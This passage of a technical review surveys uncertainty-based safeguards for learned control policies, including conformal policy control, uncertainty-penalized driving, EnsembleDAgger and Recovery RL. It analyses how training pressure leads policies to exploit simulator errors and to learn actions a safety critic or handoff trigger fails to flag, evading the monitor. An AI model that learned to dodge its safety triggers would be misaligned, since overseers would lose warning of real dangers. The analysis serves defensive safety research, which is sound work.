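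A robot's data also drift without such training. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that newer methods can handle such data, but they guarantee the error rate only over the long run, not at each step. A warning system could therefore miss several dangers in a row and still meet its guarantee. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal prediction extends in principle to any distribution, including data that depend on an agent's own choices. The general version takes too much computation to be practical, so the paper derives usable versions for particular cases.

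Even a valid estimate for every policy does not make it safe to choose among them. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that picking the most aggressive policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk the data understate. Their method instead limits how far the new policy can move from a safe one. It starts from a safe policy π₀, whose true risk is within a tolerance α, and an optimized policy π. The deployed policy gives each action a probability proportional to

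min(π(a), β π₀(a))

For example, suppose the safe policy stays in its lane with probability 0.90, changes lanes with probability 0.09 and cuts in closely with probability 0.01, while the optimized policy has probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. With β = 2, capping each optimized probability at twice the safe one gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.02, which rescale to 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07. The deployed policy therefore cuts in closely 7% of the time instead of 60%.

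To set β, the method starts near zero, where the deployed policy equals the safe one, and raises it gradually. At each value it estimates the risk from the safe policy's recorded outcomes, giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often and adding an allowance for the worst possible next outcome. It stops before the estimate exceeds α. The deployed policy's average loss is then at most

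α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one recorded example were replaced. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.069.

The theorem covers the search for β, so the guarantee applies to the policy that the method selects. The guarantee also doesn't depend on how the optimized policy was trained, so it could cover a policy trained against a detector. But it requires records of real harm under the safe policy, rather than the detector's estimates of harm, and it assumes that the situations the policy faces don't change. The exact weights are intractable, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

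They tested the method on a small language model that proposes 32-token sequences, some of which violate a constraint. The share of invalid sequences rose above 80% without the control but followed the chosen tolerance with it. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

### A driving policy trained to lower its simulator's doubt

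*Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) trains a driving policy entirely from 45 minutes of recorded highway traffic-camera video, which contains 5,596 car trajectories and about two million steps. A learned simulator predicts how a car's surroundings will look after it brakes, accelerates or steers.

The uncertainty score uses dropout, which switches off random units in a network. The simulator runs several times on the same input with different units off, and the score is the sum of the variances of its predictions. Every run uses the same random behaviour for the other drivers, so the score mainly reflects the simulator's lack of data. The policy then trains on the driving cost plus λ times this score, summed over a rollout. Training computes the exact gradient of the score with respect to each action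 by backpropagating through the simulator, which makes it a strong search for actions with low scores.

| Policy | Average distance | Reached the end of the road | Predicted driving cost | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 14.9 m | 0.0% | 0.05 | 1,081.2 |
| With penalty | 168.8 m | 73.5% | 0.13 | 0.4 |

The policy trained without the penalty had a lower predicted cost than the one trained with it, but it failed in every episode, so it was exploiting errors in the simulator. A car that never braked or steered reached the end in 16.2% of episodes. With the penalty, the average success rate was between 69% and 75% for three versions of the simulator. The test was harder than real traffic in one respect, because the other cars replayed their recorded paths and did not react to the car being tested.

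The penalty evidently worked, even under direct optimization, but about a quarter of the episodes still failed. We can't tell from the average uncertainty of 0.4 whether those failures happened in blind spots; for that we would need the score just before each crash. If it was usually low, a driver using the same score as an alarm would usually have received no warning.

### A planner that cuts uncertain rollouts short

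Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use uncertainty only after training. They take a policy trained with MBPO, the method MOPO builds on, and try to make it cope with a changed robot, for example one with a heavier torso or different friction, without changing the policy's weights.

At each step, the planner starts from the policy's own actions and improves its plan in seven rounds. It looks 5 steps ahead for Reacher, a simulated arm, and 40 for Hopper. To make the plan robust, it shifts each predicted state slightly in the direction that most lowers its value. It also cuts a planning rollout short when the largest disagreement between simulators exceeds a threshold, 0.05 for Reacher and 5.0 for Hopper. MOReL uses the same measure to end training episodes.

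On Reacher, Herremans and colleagues found that the planner did better than the original policy with the cutoff and worse without it. So a search of a few rounds was enough to exploit the simulator's errors, even with the deliberately pessimistic predictions. The experiment does not test blind spots.

The evidence covers two fairly simple robots. Herremans and colleagues tuned the method by hand, enlarging the shifts until performance on the unchanged robot collapsed and then lowering the threshold to restore it. On Hopper, planning each action with 20-step rollouts, half the length they chose, took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds, depending on the graphics processor. Even at the fastest of these speeds, the method could not control a robot that needs more than about 11 decisions per second.

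### Handing control to an expert or a fallback

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, train a novice policy to imitate an expert while the two share control. The novice is an ensemble of networks, ten for balancing a pendulum and five for HalfCheetah. It acts only if two conditions hold:

- its networks' proposed actions vary by less than a threshold (the doubt rule)
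- its average action lies close enough to the expert's (the discrepancy rule)

Otherwise the expert acts. Either way, the expert's action at each state becomes a training example. The novice trains only to match those actions and gets no reward for appearing certain. Its doubt should fall as it learns because the expert has supplied the right answer. A novelty penalty refit on simulated visits also falls, but without anyone supplying the right answer.

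On the pendulum, the doubt rule let the novice act mostly near states the expert had labelled. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered and often dangerous states where the novice and expert agreed. On HalfCheetah, the doubt rule produced a better novice for the same loss in the shared system's performance. Menda and colleagues warn that the doubt rule alone can still lead to unsafe states, because it allows any deviation from the expert where the novice is confident. The discrepancy rule limits these deviations during training, but it needs the expert's action, so a novice working alone would have only the doubt rule.

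*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) switches to a learned recovery policy instead. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability that an action will eventually violate a constraint, for example by touching an obstacle. If the estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy, which is trained to lower the estimated risk, acts in its place. The critic estimates risk rather than uncertainty, but errors in either estimate raise the same problem. The critic first trains on offline data that includes deliberate violations. For a task of pulling a block out of a pile without toppling others, this data had 20,000 steps, 363 of them in violation.

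Four of the six comparison methods used the same critic in the policy's training objective, so the study is close to a direct comparison of a penalty and a trigger. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks and 3 times on a physical surgical robot. The team tuned every method for this ratio, and a higher ratio does not mean that the critic detected the violations that still occurred.

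### How training pressure returns

Recovery RL does not use the critic in the task policy's reward, but the task policy still learns from switches to the recovery policy. When the recovery policy takes over, training records the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. Without this relabelling, the task policy kept proposing blocked actions and rarely succeeded. With it, the policy learns to propose actions that the critic does not block, which include safe actions and dangerous ones whose risk the critic underestimates.

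This may have mattered on the physical robot, where every recorded violation happened while the recovery policy was inactive. Thananjeyan and colleagues attribute these violations to the quality of the critic, but the data don't show whether the critic was poor from the start or the task policy had learned to avoid triggering it. Comparing the critic's miss rate on this policy with that on a policy trained without the switch would be one way to tell. As a safeguard, the critic keeps learning from real violations, so a missed danger can become a new training example.

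The same pressure can reach a trigger that nobody intended to train against.

If a handoff ends a training episode, the policy loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. With a reward of 1 per step, a handoff at step 20 of 100 lowers the policy's return as much as a penalty of 80 would. Halting in MOReL's simulator also removes later reward. Crediting the policy with the reward the human earns after the handoff removes that loss, but the policy may then learn to hand over whenever the human would do better. Discarding episodes with handoffs also biases the policy, because training then reinforces successful shortcuts only where the detector missed them.

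Fine-tuning a policy to reduce handoffs turns the trigger into an explicit penalty, with the value of a human's time replacing λ. Fine-tuning on what the human did after each handoff also reduces handoffs, but it teaches the policy the right action instead of only showing it that the trigger fired.

Choosing between versions of a policy applies the pressure without any gradient. Suppose a company compares three versions by how often they ask for help, and there are no false alarms:

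| Version | Episodes with a dangerous state | Detector's miss rate | Episodes with a handoff | Episodes that go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 1.98% | 0.02% |
| B | 2% | 50% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 0.99% | 0.01% |

B and C ask for help almost equally often, but B is 100 times more likely to fail unnoticed. Choosing among versions creates much weaker pressure than gradient training does. If each version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large blind spot, the chance that at least one of 20 versions has one is at most 2%, so choosing among them cannot raise the risk above that. This limit doesn't hold if the versions were trained against the trigger.

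A company can check for all of this by freezing the chosen policy and then examining episodes in which the trigger did not fire. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.02%, it would need to examine about 15,000 randomly chosen episodes and find no unnoticed failures.

### What a trigger cannot do

A runtime trigger does not improve the policy, whereas the training penalty in Henaff and colleagues' experiment produced a policy that could usually drive. The unpenalized policy's average uncertainty was about 2,700 times that of the penalized one, so a trigger with a threshold between those averages would probably have fired almost at once and left most of the driving to a human.

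A handoff also needs someone able to take over in time. The unpenalized policy travelled about 15 metres before its episodes ended, which leaves about 1.5 seconds at 10 metres per second. In EnsembleDAgger's experiments, the expert was a computer controller that could respond immediately. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, notes that the expert provides an action at every time step. This avoids the delay of human decisions, but a human expert would have to steer continuously.

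A fallback can fail even after it has been triggered. In Recovery RL's block-pulling task, 95% to 98% of the violations happened while the recovery policy was in control. Either the warning came too late or the recovery policy could not prevent the accident. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the system could call a human supervisor in such tasks instead, but that helps only if there is enough time left to intervene.

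False alarms use up the same human attention. If 2% of episodes are dangerous and the detector flags all of them plus 5% of the safe ones, about 6.9% of episodes lead to a handoff, and 71% of those handoffs are unnecessary. A detector that reacts to anything unfamiliar raises more false alarms. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings that enters one with a black ceiling. Its camera images look new, but the ceiling's color doesn't affect whether the robot will hit something.

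Given a new image, McAllister and colleagues' method generates several familiar images that could correspond to it and predicts collisions from each. If the predictions agree, the robot continues. In simulation and on data from a remote-controlled car, this improved the trade-off between the share of time the robot could drive itself and the share of impending crashes it avoided. They do not claim a guarantee for realistic unfamiliar inputs and know of no method that has one.

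Engineers can use one uncertainty score as a training penalty and reserve another to trigger handoffs. The policy then learns to avoid uncertain regions without being trained directly against the reserved score. But if both scores come from the same data or the same pretrained network, they may share errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with reward models that shared their pretraining. Training against the first score would then also lead the policy to places where the second is wrongly low.
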